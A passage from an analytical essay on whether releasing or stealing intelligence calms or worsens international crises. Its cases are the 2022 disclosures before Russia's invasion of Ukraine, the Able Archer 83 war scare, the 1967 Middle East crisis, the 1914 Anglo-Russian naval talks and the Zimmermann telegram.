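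The Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman joked that the invasion had not started on time. Teirilä points out that if exposure had prevented the war altogether, Western intelligence would have looked wrong and alarmist. The scare would also have cost Ukraine investment, with no invasion to show that the warning had been justified.

The disclosures did more to discredit Russia's pretext than to prevent the invasion. When shells hit a kindergarten in eastern Ukraine a week before the invasion, Western governments had been predicting staged incidents for a month, and many people immediately suspected one. On 24 February Putin still claimed to be protecting the people of the Donbas from genocide, the story that the fake video was supposed to support. Few Western governments believed this, but he could order the invasion without convincing them. It is harder to say whether exposure stopped any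 of the plots, because when an exposed plot never takes place, its organisers may have cancelled it or the intelligence may have been wrong.

The Americans had only limited success in persuading their allies that Russia would invade. Britain, Canada and the Baltic states agreed early on. Poland accepted this in the last two weeks before the invasion, partly because of new intelligence about the troops in Belarus, and French military intelligence did so the evening before the attack. The most useful result came in late 2021, after about a month of briefings, when the allies agreed to start planning for an invasion even though they still disagreed about how likely it was.

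The United States and several other countries agreed on sanctions days before the invasion, and NATO members were increasing their military aid two days after it began. Burns said that allied leaders had told him the credibility of American intelligence helped strengthen their unity. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and Russia's advance on Kyiv would probably have united the allies without that intelligence. The early planning better explains how fast they acted.

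Ukraine gained more from private briefings than from press reports. On 12 January Burns told Zelenskyy that Russian airborne troops meant to seize Hostomel airport, just outside Kyiv. On 18 February a Western official spent three hours briefing the head of Ukrainian military intelligence, Kyrylo Budanov, on the details. The briefings helped with some last-minute plans, and the Ukrainians narrowly won the battle there. Budanov's officers had also rented safe houses and withdrawn large amounts of cash under cover of a training exercise. In December the United States sent specialists to look for Russian malware in Ukraine's transport and military networks. According to Gustafson and colleagues, the intelligence also strengthened the case in London for sending Ukraine anti-tank missiles.

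But many Ukrainian preparations never went beyond planning. The commander-in-chief, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, could not legally move large forces without martial law, and Ukraine's security council rejected it on 22 February. When the invasion began, Russian troops north of Kyiv outnumbered the defenders by twelve to one. Zaluzhnyi believes that the delay seriously harmed Ukraine. A general in military intelligence told the Guardian that if Zelenskyy had told everyone to prepare, millions would have fled and the country would most likely have fallen. There is no good way to test either claim. The public warnings made Zelenskyy's position harder because they alarmed Ukrainians while he was trying to keep them calm.

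### Why Putin attacked anyway

Putin may have decided to invade before the American disclosures began. Some CIA analysts later thought the most likely time was the first half of 2020, when he changed the constitution so that he could stay in power and then spent months in isolation reading Russian history, but the agency never established this. In December 2021 Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, was still saying that Putin had not decided. Both views could be right if Putin decided to prepare an invasion long before he decided to launch it.

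An early decision by Putin to invade would have made deterrence harder but still possible, because a leader can call off an attack until the last hours. On 21 February Kozak, who had only just realised that an invasion was coming, told Putin at a meeting that it would be a disaster and kept arguing with him alone afterwards, but by then, at least, Putin would not change his mind.

The threatened penalties may also have been too weak to deter Russia. Jones cites the political scientist Bettina Renz, who argues that the Kremlin expected to withstand any sanctions. Russia had built up large financial reserves, Europe depended on its gas, and Western governments had reacted mildly when it annexed Crimea in 2014. Biden had also ruled out using American troops to defend Ukraine.

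A third explanation is that exposure does little to deter a leader who expects to win quickly, as plenty of evidence suggests Putin did. Some Russian soldiers packed dress uniforms for a victory parade, and the army spared Ukraine's power and telephone networks because it expected to use them within days. A few hours into the invasion, Putin told Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, that it would be over in a few weeks.

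These last two explanations are connected, because the penalty needed to deter an attack depends on how confident the attacker is. Suppose a leader values control of a neighbour at 100 and already has influence there worth 40. He expects an attack to do him 10 worth of harm, and if it fails he will also lose his influence. If he puts his chance of success at 90%, attacking is worth 90 minus 10, or 80, so sanctions will deter him only if he expects them to do more than 40 worth of harm. If he puts his chance at 45%, attacking is worth only 35, so he won't attack even without the threat of sanctions.

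Publishing the plan could therefore have deterred Putin by making him expect the war to hurt Russia more or to be less likely to succeed. Jones thinks the detailed releases were a step towards convincing him that he would fail. But American officials were also telling journalists that Russia could overwhelm Ukraine's army fairly quickly and might then struggle with an occupation. If Putin paid attention to these forecasts, they would have confirmed what he already believed about the first stage of the war.

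Putin's expectation of a quick victory is the best documented of the three explanations, and it helps to explain why he found the threatened consequences bearable. But Russia fought on after its failure at Kyiv, so he was willing to accept far worse consequences than he had first expected, and tougher threats might have failed too. Publicity was probably not the main obstacle, because Burns had delivered his warning a month before the leak to the *Washington Post*, when Putin could still have backed down without much embarrassment.

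A single case cannot prove Gustafson and colleagues' conclusion that governments can never treat the release of intelligence as part of a strategy to deter an assault. Jones claims more narrowly that disclosure has limited power over a determined adversary, especially when the disclosing government has ruled out force. Disclosure may work better against an action that depends on secrecy or matters less to the leader considering it. Teirilä notes that a year into the war the United States was openly considering releasing intelligence about Chinese arms supplies to Russia, in the hope of discouraging them.

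### What Russian records could settle

The best evidence would be successive drafts of the war plan, if they survive in the general staff's archive. A firm order to attack dated before November 2021, with no sign that anyone reviewed it after Burns's visit, would suggest that Putin had already decided. If planners postponed the attack in December or January and cited the American leaks as the reason in a memorandum, Jones would be right about the delay.

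To judge whether the threatened penalties were too small, historians would need to know what Putin's economic officials told him about sanctions and how he replied. If he accepted a high estimate of the damage and invaded anyway because he thought the gains were worth it, only a much larger threat could have stopped him. If he dismissed the estimate because he thought Europe would accept a quick victory and soon lift the sanctions, the threat failed because of his confidence in the army. Reports from the Russian intelligence services on Ukrainian opinion, with any comments he wrote on them, would help show where that confidence came from.

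Some of this may never have been written down, because Putin confided in so few people. Those who knew will also have reason to claim later that they warned him.

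## Able Archer 83 and the spies who reported fear and reassurance

In November 1983 NATO rehearsed a nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and some Soviet air units went on alert. Historians have many of the Warsaw Pact's records from this scare, whereas they still lack the Russian records for 2022. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* notes that some historians think this was the most dangerous moment of the Cold War after the Cuban missile crisis, while others find it much less dramatic. One spy told the British that Moscow was afraid, and another says he told Moscow that no attack was coming.

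### What was new in the exercise

Relations between the superpowers were already very bad. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. NATO was about to install American Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, believed they could reach his country in about six minutes. He was seriously ill and had not appeared in public since August.

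Able Archer was a yearly command-post exercise in which headquarters practised sending the messages they would need in a war. It came at the end of Autumn Forge, a much larger series of manoeuvres involving troops. In the script for 1983, Soviet forces invaded West Germany on 4 November with chemical weapons. NATO could not stop them, so it fired nuclear weapons at cities in Eastern Europe and then launched a bigger nuclear attack. The headquarters acted this out from 7 to 11 November.

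Soviet analysts had watched earlier versions of the exercise, but NATO changed it in 1983. The National Security Archive (2025), a group at George Washington University that campaigns for the release of government documents, quotes a British report of March 1984 on the changes. NATO had substantially revised the procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war. In earlier years its forces had begun the exercise at general alert, but in 1983 they began at normal readiness, and a series of messages moved them to general alert on paper. Someone listening in could therefore have heard NATO apparently preparing for war from the beginning.

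*The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) adds that Autumn Forge included a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers, and that some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying dummy warheads, though it is uncertain whether they did so during Able Archer itself. As a precaution, the White House had kept President Reagan, the vice-president and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of the game so that it would look like a rehearsal.

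### The KGB's watch for a surprise attack

Andropov ran the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, until 1982. In May 1981 he told its officers that their main objective was "not to miss" the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive (2018) published the text of his speech from the KGB's files in Ukraine. The programme that followed was known as RYaN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". Most senior Soviet commanders had lived through the German invasion of 1941, and they did not want another leader to be surprised by an attack as Stalin had been.

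In February 1983 the KGB sent some of its stations abroad a list of things to find out, including where Western leaders would shelter in a war, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing. Officers had to report on some of these at least every two weeks. The instructions warned that NATO might disguise preparations for an attack as manoeuvres, so an exercise like Able Archer could look suspicious.

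RYaN also had a computer model meant to combine the evidence. According to Jones and colleagues, it used 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors and rated Soviet power in 1984 at only 45% of American power.

### The case that the danger was real

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel outside the intelligence agencies that advises the White House, produced the fullest American inquiry, *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990). The 94-page report draws on intelligence files and more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. It concludes that the United States may have inadvertently put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger".

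The board found that the Soviets responded on a far larger scale than they had to earlier exercises. They flew more than 36 intelligence missions and grounded nearly all other aircraft from 4 to 10 November, probably to have them ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. The board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, though it admitted that it was hard to tell how worried they were. Much of the intelligence behind these findings is still secret.

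The board took up the subject because of a complaint from Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, who in 1983 was the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe. When he learned of the Soviet alert, he told his commander that there was not enough evidence to raise American readiness. In January 1989, shortly before retiring, he wrote a memorandum saying that the alert of the Soviet 4th Air Army had included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. He asked what might have happened if he had recommended a precautionary alert. The CIA accepted in its reply that another officer might have done so, with "serious escalatory consequences".

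Soviet military writers also complained about the exercises. On 19 November the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote in the newspaper *Pravda* that NATO's exercises were becoming harder to tell apart from a real deployment. This is weak evidence of fear, because the Soviet government was campaigning against the new American missiles and wanted NATO to look dangerous. The same complaint appeared in the General Staff's confidential journal in February 1984, which is better evidence because the readers were Soviet officers. But the article attributed the claim to "Western military observers". The National Security Archive suggests that the author may have used the phrase as cover for criticising the Soviet military.

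The State Department printed Perroots's memorandum in February 2021, in its official history of American foreign policy. In November 2025 the *Washington Post* revealed that the department had reissued the volume without 15 pages on the episode, including the memorandum and the CIA's reply. The department said the courts had upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original memorandum. According to the National Security Archive, the appeals court had not addressed the removal of a text that was already public. The Archive has put the pages back online, but historians still cannot check the department's transcription against the original.

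### The case from the Warsaw Pact's archives

The historian Simon Miles objects in his 2020 article *The War Scare That Wasn't* that most of this evidence shows what Americans thought the Soviets were thinking. He used East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet files and interviews with former Soviet officials to argue that Soviet leaders never expected an attack or considered striking first.

He begins by describing RYaN as a research project years from completion. About a month before Able Archer, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB's foreign intelligence, told his East German colleagues that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". The KGB did not settle on a final list of 292 warning signs until 1986. This is convincing evidence that RYaN's computer system was unfinished. But Kryuchkov also told the East Germans that some KGB officers abroad were already reporting every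 two weeks, so the human part of RYaN was working.

Files from two of Moscow's allies show little alarm. In September 1983 East Germany's defence minister told its leader, Erich Honecker, that the exercise would go much as in earlier years. An East German military report described the script and said it did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. Both documents predate the exercise, so they cannot show how anyone reacted to the unusual messages in November. But a Czechoslovak intelligence report written afterwards gave Able Archer barely more than a page.

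The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, discussed only domestic matters when it met on 15 November. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, later said the exercise had never come to its attention. However, Andropov was governing largely from his hospital bed and could have discussed the exercise there with a few generals. Miles replies that Andropov's bodyguards remembered no emergency visits, and that the Politburo had held an emergency meeting the day after the Korean airliner was shot down.

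Miles also reports that the Warsaw Pact ended its alert on 9 November, the day he says the script turned nuclear. Officers who feared that the exercise was hiding a nuclear attack would hardly have relaxed then. However, the alert may not have fully ended that day, because the advisory board found that Soviet aircraft stayed grounded until 10 November.

The interviews mostly support Miles, but less firmly than his quotations suggest. Viktor Yesin, who oversaw medium-range nuclear missiles at the headquarters of the Soviet missile forces, said they knew NATO was holding an exercise and not preparing a nuclear strike. Miles quotes this but omits Yesin's next remark, that they "couldn't fully eliminate the chance" of one. Yesin also recalled that his forces went on combat alert, though they never came close to launching. Several other officials did not remember Able Archer at all, but they may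 have known it only as part of Autumn Forge, as many Soviet officers did. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, for example, did not recognise the name but counted Autumn Forge among NATO's most dangerous exercises.

### What the documents settle

Both sides in this argument accept that some Soviet air units in Eastern Europe went on an unusual alert, that the KGB was looking for signs of a surprise attack, and that the Soviet Union was not about to launch its missiles. Even the National Security Archive, which has done much to publicise the war scare, wrote in 2018 that there was no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch.

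Researchers still disagree about what the aircraft were carrying. When Perroots's memorandum came out in 2021, Jones and Hoffman wrote in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* that fighter-bombers in East Germany had been loaded with nuclear bombs. Miles (2021) replied in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* that the memorandum describes aircraft fitted with a radar-jamming device, which does not prove they carried live nuclear weapons. He also cited an American intelligence estimate of May 1984, according to which a government expecting a NATO attack would have alerted far more than a few air units.

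Miles also points out that Perroots had learned nothing new about Soviet forces between 1983 and 1989. Perroots became more alarmed because he had heard a Soviet defector's account of the mood in Moscow. His later view therefore depends partly on that account, although his report of the alert does not.

Miles has the stronger case against the popular story that Soviet leaders nearly ordered a first strike. But Perroots was mainly worried about what would have happened if he had recommended an alert. American aircraft would have begun real preparations while Soviet aircraft were already on alert, and each side would have seen something more threatening than a scripted exercise. Soviet generals were calm in 1983 partly because NATO's real forces were not preparing for war, so their calm is a poor guide to how they would have reacted to such preparations.

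### What Gordievsky told London

The defector was Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer at the Soviet embassy in London who was secretly working for the British. He told them about RYaN and growing fear in Moscow. He later said he had seen an urgent telegram from KGB headquarters on 8 or 9 November 1983 reporting an alert at American bases. He concluded that Moscow thought the Americans might have begun the countdown to nuclear war.

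Documents from Ukraine and East Germany confirm much of Gordievsky's account of RYaN, but his account of the telegram remains unconfirmed. Miles found no copy in the archives, and KGB officers who were in Washington at the time do not remember receiving one.

His reports mattered because Western officials had trouble believing what Soviet leaders told them openly. In June 1983 Andropov warned Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador to Moscow, that war could come through miscalculation. He may have meant it, but Soviet leaders had a strong motive to exaggerate their fear, because frightened West Europeans might refuse the new missiles. The KGB's secret instructions to its officers were more convincing because they weren't meant for Western readers.

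In April 1984 the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, asked her ministers how to remove the danger that the Soviet Union would misjudge Western intentions and overreact. She also wanted advice on raising the matter with the Americans. In Washington, some officials suspected that the British were using the scare to make Reagan soften his language and delay the missile deployment. The American estimate of May 1984 found that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war.

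Reagan's own view is harder to establish. In 1988 his former national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, recalled that Reagan had seen Gordievsky's reports as part of a Soviet propaganda campaign. In McFarlane's account, Reagan thought the Soviets were either strangely paranoid or pretending to be afraid to sway the Americans, and that he should ignore them either way. But on 18 November 1983, a week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the Americans ought to tell them nobody intended to attack them.

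The diary is better evidence, because Reagan wrote it at the time and McFarlane was remembering conversations years later. Both describe the Soviets as paranoid, and they differ mainly on whether Reagan wanted to do anything about their paranoia. He seems to have been undecided for some time. Near the end of the scare he asked his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or were just "huffing and puffing". In June 1984, after reading a CIA memorandum on Soviet military activity, he called the events "really scary".

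The diary entry does not mention Gordievsky or Able Archer, so it cannot show that either changed Reagan's mind. American intelligence took a week to report that the Soviet aircraft had been grounded, and the president's daily briefings did not mention the exercise while it was under way. Reagan had other reasons to think about nuclear war. In October he had watched *The Day After*, a television film about a Soviet nuclear attack on Kansas, and written that it left him "greatly depressed".

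### What Rupp told East Berlin

Rainer Rupp, a German official at NATO headquarters in Brussels, spied for the Stasi, the East German security service. The Berliner's *Cooling the Cold War*, an interview with Rupp, says in its introduction that his information arguably prevented a third world war. Rupp has said that his handlers asked him on 9 November 1983 whether NATO was preparing a nuclear attack, and that he told them he could see no sign of it.

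Rupp plausibly sent such a report, because he had the access and East Berlin had good reason to ask. But the evidence is thin. Miles, who worked in the Stasi's archives, cites no message from Rupp and relies instead on the memoirs of Markus Wolf, who ran East German foreign intelligence, and on an article by Gordon Barrass, a former member of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee. Wolf's service destroyed most of its files in 1990, so any such report may no longer exist.

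Rupp's testimony does not clearly favour either side. In letters in Unredacted's *War Scare*, Nate Jones of the National Security Archive pointed out that Rupp had also said he was told the Russians were "really scared". In 2015 Rupp went further and said the Soviets had been completely convinced that the exercise was cover for a real strike. Barrass replied that readers should take this remark with "a good pinch of salt", although he had accepted Rupp's word about the reassuring report. Rupp had an interest in both claims, since his report could have saved the world only if Moscow had been badly frightened.

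Even if Rupp's report reached Moscow, the Soviets had another source of reassurance. A general on the Soviet staff said that they listened every hour to the signals NATO used to test its nuclear command network, and believed they would recognise an order to fire. The report may have confirmed what Soviet officers had already concluded.

### Why a stolen secret can reassure

Suppose that Soviet analysts put the chance that an exercise is hiding an attack at 5%. If NATO announces that it is only an exercise, the chance stays at 5%, because NATO would make the same announcement before a real attack. Now suppose that a spy at NATO headquarters would notice the preparations for a real attack four times in five, and would wrongly see them in a harmless exercise one time in twenty. If he reports nothing unusual, the chance of an attack falls to about 1%:

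(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.01

Rupp's report was better evidence than the announcement because it would probably have been different if NATO had been planning to attack. This was true only while NATO did not know about him. If it had known, it could have arranged for him to see nothing alarming, and his report would have been no better than the announcement. NATO therefore could not have used Rupp to calm Moscow on purpose. Reconnaissance satellites, by contrast, keep most of their value when the other side knows about them.

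The spy must also be senior enough to learn of any coming attack. Rupp, in Brussels, might not have heard about a surprise strike planned by a few people in Washington. In 2022 Putin's deputy chief of staff did not know about the invasion plan until days before it began, so a spy in his office would have falsely reassured Kyiv.

A stolen document can also fail to reassure because the thief's government misreads it. In July 1981 Andropov thanked the Stasi for a NATO manual and asked for an assessment of NATO's preparations for war, according to Unredacted (2014). Stasi spies obtained NATO's war plans. The Wilson Center's *East German Spying Reveals NATO War Plans* describes them as essentially defensive, but says that East German and Soviet leaders saw them as cover for a first strike. A plan for defending West Germany did not rule out an attack, so a reader who already expected one could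 dismiss the plan. Rupp's report addressed the narrower question of whether NATO was getting ready to attack that week.

### How RYaN's rules produced alarm

RYaN made it harder for spies to reassure anyone. Gordievsky wrote that KGB stations had to pass on alarming information even if their officers did not believe it. An officer who thought the alarm was absurd therefore sent much the same report as one who was terrified. Headquarters could not tell from the reports which officer was right.

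The list of warning signs made this worse because many of them, such as unusually full car parks at government buildings and large blood drives, were common in peacetime. Suppose a station watches for 50 such signs, and each has a 4% chance of appearing in any fortnight for some innocent and unrelated reason. The station will then have at least one sign to report in 87% of fortnights, even if nobody is planning a war. Wolf saw this problem, and in 1984 he wrote of the need to avoid being deceived by the indicators and to keep asking whether a real crisis existed.

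The advisory board thought that RYaN had created a cycle in which anxious leaders demanded more reports, which made them more anxious. Miles doubts that the leaders paid attention to the reports, and Gordievsky himself said that Soviet intelligence professionals did not take the system seriously, which, if true, limited the harm that Moscow's demands for reports could do.

The same rules may have misled the British. The historian Mark Kramer, whose explanation Miles finds the most plausible, suggests that KGB informants passed on baseless rumours about Able Archer and that Gordievsky mistook these for the views of Soviet leaders. If so, Thatcher was responding to a fear that the KGB's reporting rules had partly created. In her case the exaggeration probably did little harm, because it led her to look for ways to calm the Soviets.

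## Crises made worse by what was revealed

Gordievsky's reports made Thatcher more conciliatory, but other governments have learned things about a rival that made a crisis harder to settle. The American political scientists Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord argued in *The Surprising Logic of Transparency* (1999) that openness often has this effect.

### Seven crises in which neither side wanted war

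Finel and Lord studied seven crises, four of which ended in war, although they judged that neither side wanted to fight in any of them. The earliest led to the War of 1812 between Britain and the United States, and the latest was the 1969 border clash between China and the Soviet Union. The others included the confrontation between Britain and France at Fashoda in 1898, the outbreak of the First World War and the Middle East crisis of 1967.

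According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information*, Finel and Lord found that transparency often made crises worse. They could not tell what effect it had in 1914, and in one crisis a lack of transparency seemed to let tensions ease. This choice of cases should favour the view that openness prevents war, because when neither side wants a war, a mistake about the other's intentions is a likely cause of one, and openness should reduce such mistakes.

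They treated transparency as a feature of a country's institutions. A state was transparent if a free press, open political debate and similar arrangements gave outsiders information about it. By this standard, Israel was transparent in 1967 and Egypt was not.

### What Nasser could read about Israel

In early 1967 Palestinian guerrillas with Syrian support were raiding Israel, and on 7 April Israeli pilots shot down six Syrian fighters. Israeli leaders then publicly threatened Syria. On 12 May a news agency quoted an unnamed senior Israeli who spoke of military action to bring down the Syrian government. The next day the Soviet Union privately gave Egypt, Syria's ally, a false report that Israel was massing ten or more brigades on the Syrian border.

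President Nasser began sending troops into the Sinai on 14 May. He also sent his chief of staff, Mohamed Fawzi, to Syria, where Fawzi found no sign of the brigades. Israel offered to show the Soviet ambassador the border, but he refused to go. On 15 May Israel held its Independence Day parade in Jerusalem without tanks, because its armistice with Jordan restricted heavy weapons there, and some Arab observers concluded that the tanks must be in the north.

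Nasser next told the United Nations to withdraw its peacekeepers from the Sinai. On 22 May he announced that he was closing the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, which used them to reach Israel's southern port of Eilat. Israel had warned since 1957 that it would regard a closure as grounds for war.

For two weeks Israelis argued publicly about what to do. The prime minister, Levi Eshkol, wanted to give American diplomacy time, while his generals pressed him to attack and newspapers called for a stronger leader. On 28 May he stumbled over his words in a live radio address, which alarmed many listeners. Four days later he gave the defence ministry to Moshe Dayan, a popular former general. Dayan told reporters on 3 June that it was too late to respond to the blockade by force and too early to say whether diplomacy had failed. Israel attacked on 5 June and within six days had taken the Sinai,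 Gaza, the West Bank and the Golan Heights.

Finel and Lord think the Israeli press misled Nasser. It highlighted the most warlike statements, which made Israel look more aggressive than it was. It also reported how divided Israelis were, which encouraged him to think he could safely prolong the crisis for political gain. He had so much material that he could "see whatever he wanted and confirm existing misperceptions about Israeli intentions".

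Some of the evidence does not fit this account well. The most damaging report was false and reached Nasser privately from Moscow, although Israel's public threats made it easier to believe. His own chief of staff then told him it was wrong, but he carried on. In a speech that July, he claimed to have put the chance of war at 20% when he moved his troops and at 50% or more when he closed the straits. He may have been exaggerating his foresight after the defeat. If he was telling the truth, he knowingly took a large risk, and his confidence in his army did more harm than what he read in Israeli newspapers.

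Egyptian secrecy also contributed to the war. Israeli leaders could see an army gathering in the Sinai but could not tell whether Nasser meant to use it. If Egypt had been more open, they might have been less afraid, or they might have learned that Nasser's military chief was planning an air attack on Israel.

### Whether the study measures information or noise

Seven crises are too few to establish how often openness does harm. The effect in 1914 was unclear, which leaves six. Even if openness had made five of those six worse, that could be chance, since a fair coin lands heads at least five times in six tosses about 11% of the time.

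The selection effect that Fearon described can distort any study of crises alone, so how Finel and Lord chose their crises matters more than how many they studied. The judgement that neither side wanted war is also open to dispute, especially for 1914. To find out whether openness raises the risk of war, researchers would need to compare open and closed states in similar disputes, including disputes that never became crises.

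A free press produces a great deal of material, but much of it comes from people who do not know what the government will do, and Roberta Wohlstetter would have called this noise. Suppose Israel has decided to fight, and each politician or columnist who predicts its behaviour is right 55% of the time. Of 20 independent statements, about 11 will predict war and nine will predict restraint. A foreign leader who starts at 50% and weighs all 20 should raise his estimate of the chance of war to about 60%. A leader who hopes for restraint and notices only the nine statements that predict it will lower his estimate to 14%. If the press prints 40 such statements, the first leader will reach 69% and the second 3%.

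More openness therefore helps leaders who read the evidence carefully, but it makes wishful thinkers more confident in their mistakes. Finel and Lord's evidence about 1967 shows how wishful leaders might behave, but not that leaders are usually wishful. It is not evidence against satellites or inspections, which produce fewer and more reliable signals than newspapers do. Public debate can also leave a decision hidden. Reporters could follow the quarrels in Eshkol's cabinet, but Israel kept the date of its attack secret.

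Lord wrote in 2001 that transparency is good for international politics on balance, though "unlikely to be an easy route to peace". Neither Finel nor Lord concluded that governments should be more secretive.

### The Anglo-Russian naval talks of 1914

Accurate information can also make a crisis worse. Benno von Siebert, a secretary at the Russian embassy in London, secretly gave Germany copies of the embassy's correspondence. In March 1919 the historian Theodor Schiemann, a former adviser to the Kaiser, revealed that Germany had regularly received the Russian ambassador's dispatches from 1909 to 1914. According to *German Spies in London*, a newspaper report of his disclosure on Papers Past, officials hid the dispatches from the Kaiser in case he mentioned them in public.

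In April 1914 Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, visited Paris, where the French urged him to begin naval talks with Russia. They hoped to bring Britain closer to Russia without asking for a formal alliance. The British cabinet approved the talks in May. The German foreign ministry learned of them from Siebert's copies and leaked the story to a newspaper, the *Berliner Tageblatt*, without revealing its source.

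Grey's public answers were narrowly worded. On 28 April, days after Grey returned from Paris, an MP asked him whether he knew of recent demands for a further military understanding with France and Russia, with a view to joint action on the Continent. He said he did not (Hansard, 1914). He could have defended this answer, since naval talks were arguably a different matter. On 11 June he told the House of Commons that no unpublished agreement limited Britain's freedom to stay out of a war, and that no negotiations under way would limit it. This was true, but listeners could not tell from it that the cabinet had just approved talks with the Russian navy.

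The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, could compare these answers with the stolen letters. His assistant Kurt Riezler wrote in his diary in early July that Bethmann took the talks very seriously and saw them as the last link in a chain around Germany. Historians are cautious about the entry because Riezler seems to have reworked this part of the diary later. If it is accurate, the intelligence strengthened the fear that Germany's position would only get worse, and that fear was an argument for supporting Austria-Hungary against Serbia at once.

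The effect on German decisions was probably small. Bethmann already feared Russia's growing army and railways, and Austria-Hungary wanted to punish Serbia for the murder of its heir to the throne on 28 June. According to Mombauer's *Sir Edward Grey, Germany, and the Origins of the First World War* (2016), German leaders also kept hoping until the last days of the crisis that Britain would stay neutral. If Siebert's letters had convinced them that Britain was committed to Russia, they should have given up that hope and perhaps been more careful. Mombauer argues that the continental governments made their decisions regardless of what Grey did.

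The leak may have done more damage to Grey's standing as a mediator, since Bethmann had reason to think him evasive. But later German anger may have had other causes. The Kaiser called Grey "a false dog", but if Schiemann was right, the Kaiser had never seen the letters. Mombauer traces the insults to misunderstandings during the crisis.

Britain and Germany were also trying to improve relations that summer. Grey's private secretary, Sir William Tyrrell, was planning a secret visit to Germany, though it never took place. *Détente 1914* (Otte, 2013) presents the plan as a sign of a growing détente among the great powers. A German official who knew only what Siebert sent him would have seen Britain's approach to Russia but not its approach to Germany, so even accurate letters could give him a one-sided picture of British policy.

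### A German offer to Mexico

In January 1917 Germany was about to let its submarines sink merchant ships without warning, including those of neutral countries. This was likely to bring the United States into the war. On 16 January the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a telegram proposing that, if the United States entered the war, Mexico should join Germany and recover Texas, New Mexico and Arizona.

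Germany sent the Zimmermann telegram through the American embassy in Berlin, and British codebreakers found it by reading American diplomatic traffic. They could not simply hand it to the Americans without revealing this. Ehrman's *The Zimmermann Telegram* (2013), a review of Thomas Boghardt's history of the same name, describes how the head of British naval codebreaking staged an elaborate deception to hide the spying from the Americans, who did not find out until the 1930s.

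American newspapers published the telegram on 1 March. Many readers thought it was an Allied forgery, because their government could not reveal how Britain had obtained it. Zimmermann then settled the matter by confirming it was real. The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers Zimmermann Telegram* quotes his reply to reporters: "I cannot deny it. It is true." Russian officials made no such admission about the plots the Biden administration alleged in 2022.

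Congress declared war on 6 April, and historians disagree about how much the telegram contributed. Rinke's *Zimmermann Telegram* says it outraged Americans and helped prepare them for war. A review on HistoryNet says the submarines brought the United States to the brink of war and the telegram seems to have pushed it over. Boghardt, as Ehrman summarises his argument, holds that the uproar soon faded and changed few minds about intervention, and that President Wilson asked for war because of the submarines.

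The sequence of events supports Boghardt's view. Wilson had broken off diplomatic relations with Germany on 3 February, weeks before he saw the telegram. On 4 March, the day after Zimmermann admitted the telegram was genuine, a small group of senators blocked Wilson's plan to arm American merchant ships, so the telegram had not won over the firmest opponents of war. After submarines sank three American ships in mid-March, Wilson's cabinet unanimously advised him to go to war. He mentioned the telegram in his speech to Congress on 2 April, but most of the speech was about the submarines. The revelation probably made the decision more popular, but Wilson would very likely have asked for war without it.

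### Why the remedies differ

In 1967 the harm came partly from noise, which let Nasser believe what suited him. He misjudged what Israel would do, so a blunt private message might have helped if he had believed it. Eshkol could have told him secretly that Israel would fight over the straits, but the message would have had to sound different from the threats Israeli politicians were already making.

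Siebert's letters and Zimmermann's telegram did harm because they revealed real hostility, or at least preparations for it. Bethmann was right that Britain was discussing naval co-operation with Russia, and Germany had indeed offered American territory to Mexico. Bethmann and the Americans could still misread the details, since the naval talks had barely begun and Germany's offer applied only if the United States entered the war. But a full explanation of either plan would have done little to reassure them.

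Publicity can also make concessions humiliating, even when both governments understand each other. Jordanian and Saudi broadcasters mocked Nasser for sheltering behind the UN peacekeepers, which gave him a reason to send them away. After he announced the blockade to the whole Arab world, lifting it would have looked like surrender. France backed down at Fashoda, but Finel and Lord describe its retreat as "a humiliating defeat". A private understanding might help, since neither leader would have to give way in public.

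### When the truth comes too late

Optimists can reply that these revelations did harm because they came late or by the wrong route. If Grey had told the German ambassador about the naval talks in May 1914, Berlin would have disliked the news, but it could have asked what the talks covered. Because German officials learned of the talks from a spy instead, they could not question Grey in detail without putting the spy at risk. They also knew that Grey was being less than frank, which gave Bethmann a second reason for distrust that an open announcement would have avoided.

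The reply also applies in part to 1967. Fawzi's report that there were no Israeli brigades on the Syrian border reached Nasser after he had started moving troops, with much publicity. If he had known a few days earlier, he might not have started. But he had another week before he closed the straits, and during that week the UN also reported that its observers had found no build-up on either side of the border. Leaders who gain prestige by responding to a threat may be unwilling to back down and lose it, even after learning that the threat wasn't real.

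Revealing the Zimmermann telegram earlier probably would not have helped in 1917. Britain had the telegram for about five weeks before passing it on, and showing it to Washington in January would only have angered the Americans sooner. The United States would probably have gone to war over Germany's openly announced submarine campaign alone, even if the German foreign ministry had expected others to read its messages and so might never have offered Mexico an alliance.

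## Whether democratic openness makes threats believable

Nasser misread Israel in 1967 even though he could follow its politics in the newspapers. Many political scientists nevertheless expect open politics to help in a crisis, because foreigners who can watch a country's politicians argue should find it easier to tell a real threat from a bluff. If so, democracies can show their resolve, which satellites and inspectors can rarely reveal.

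### How open politics could expose a bluff

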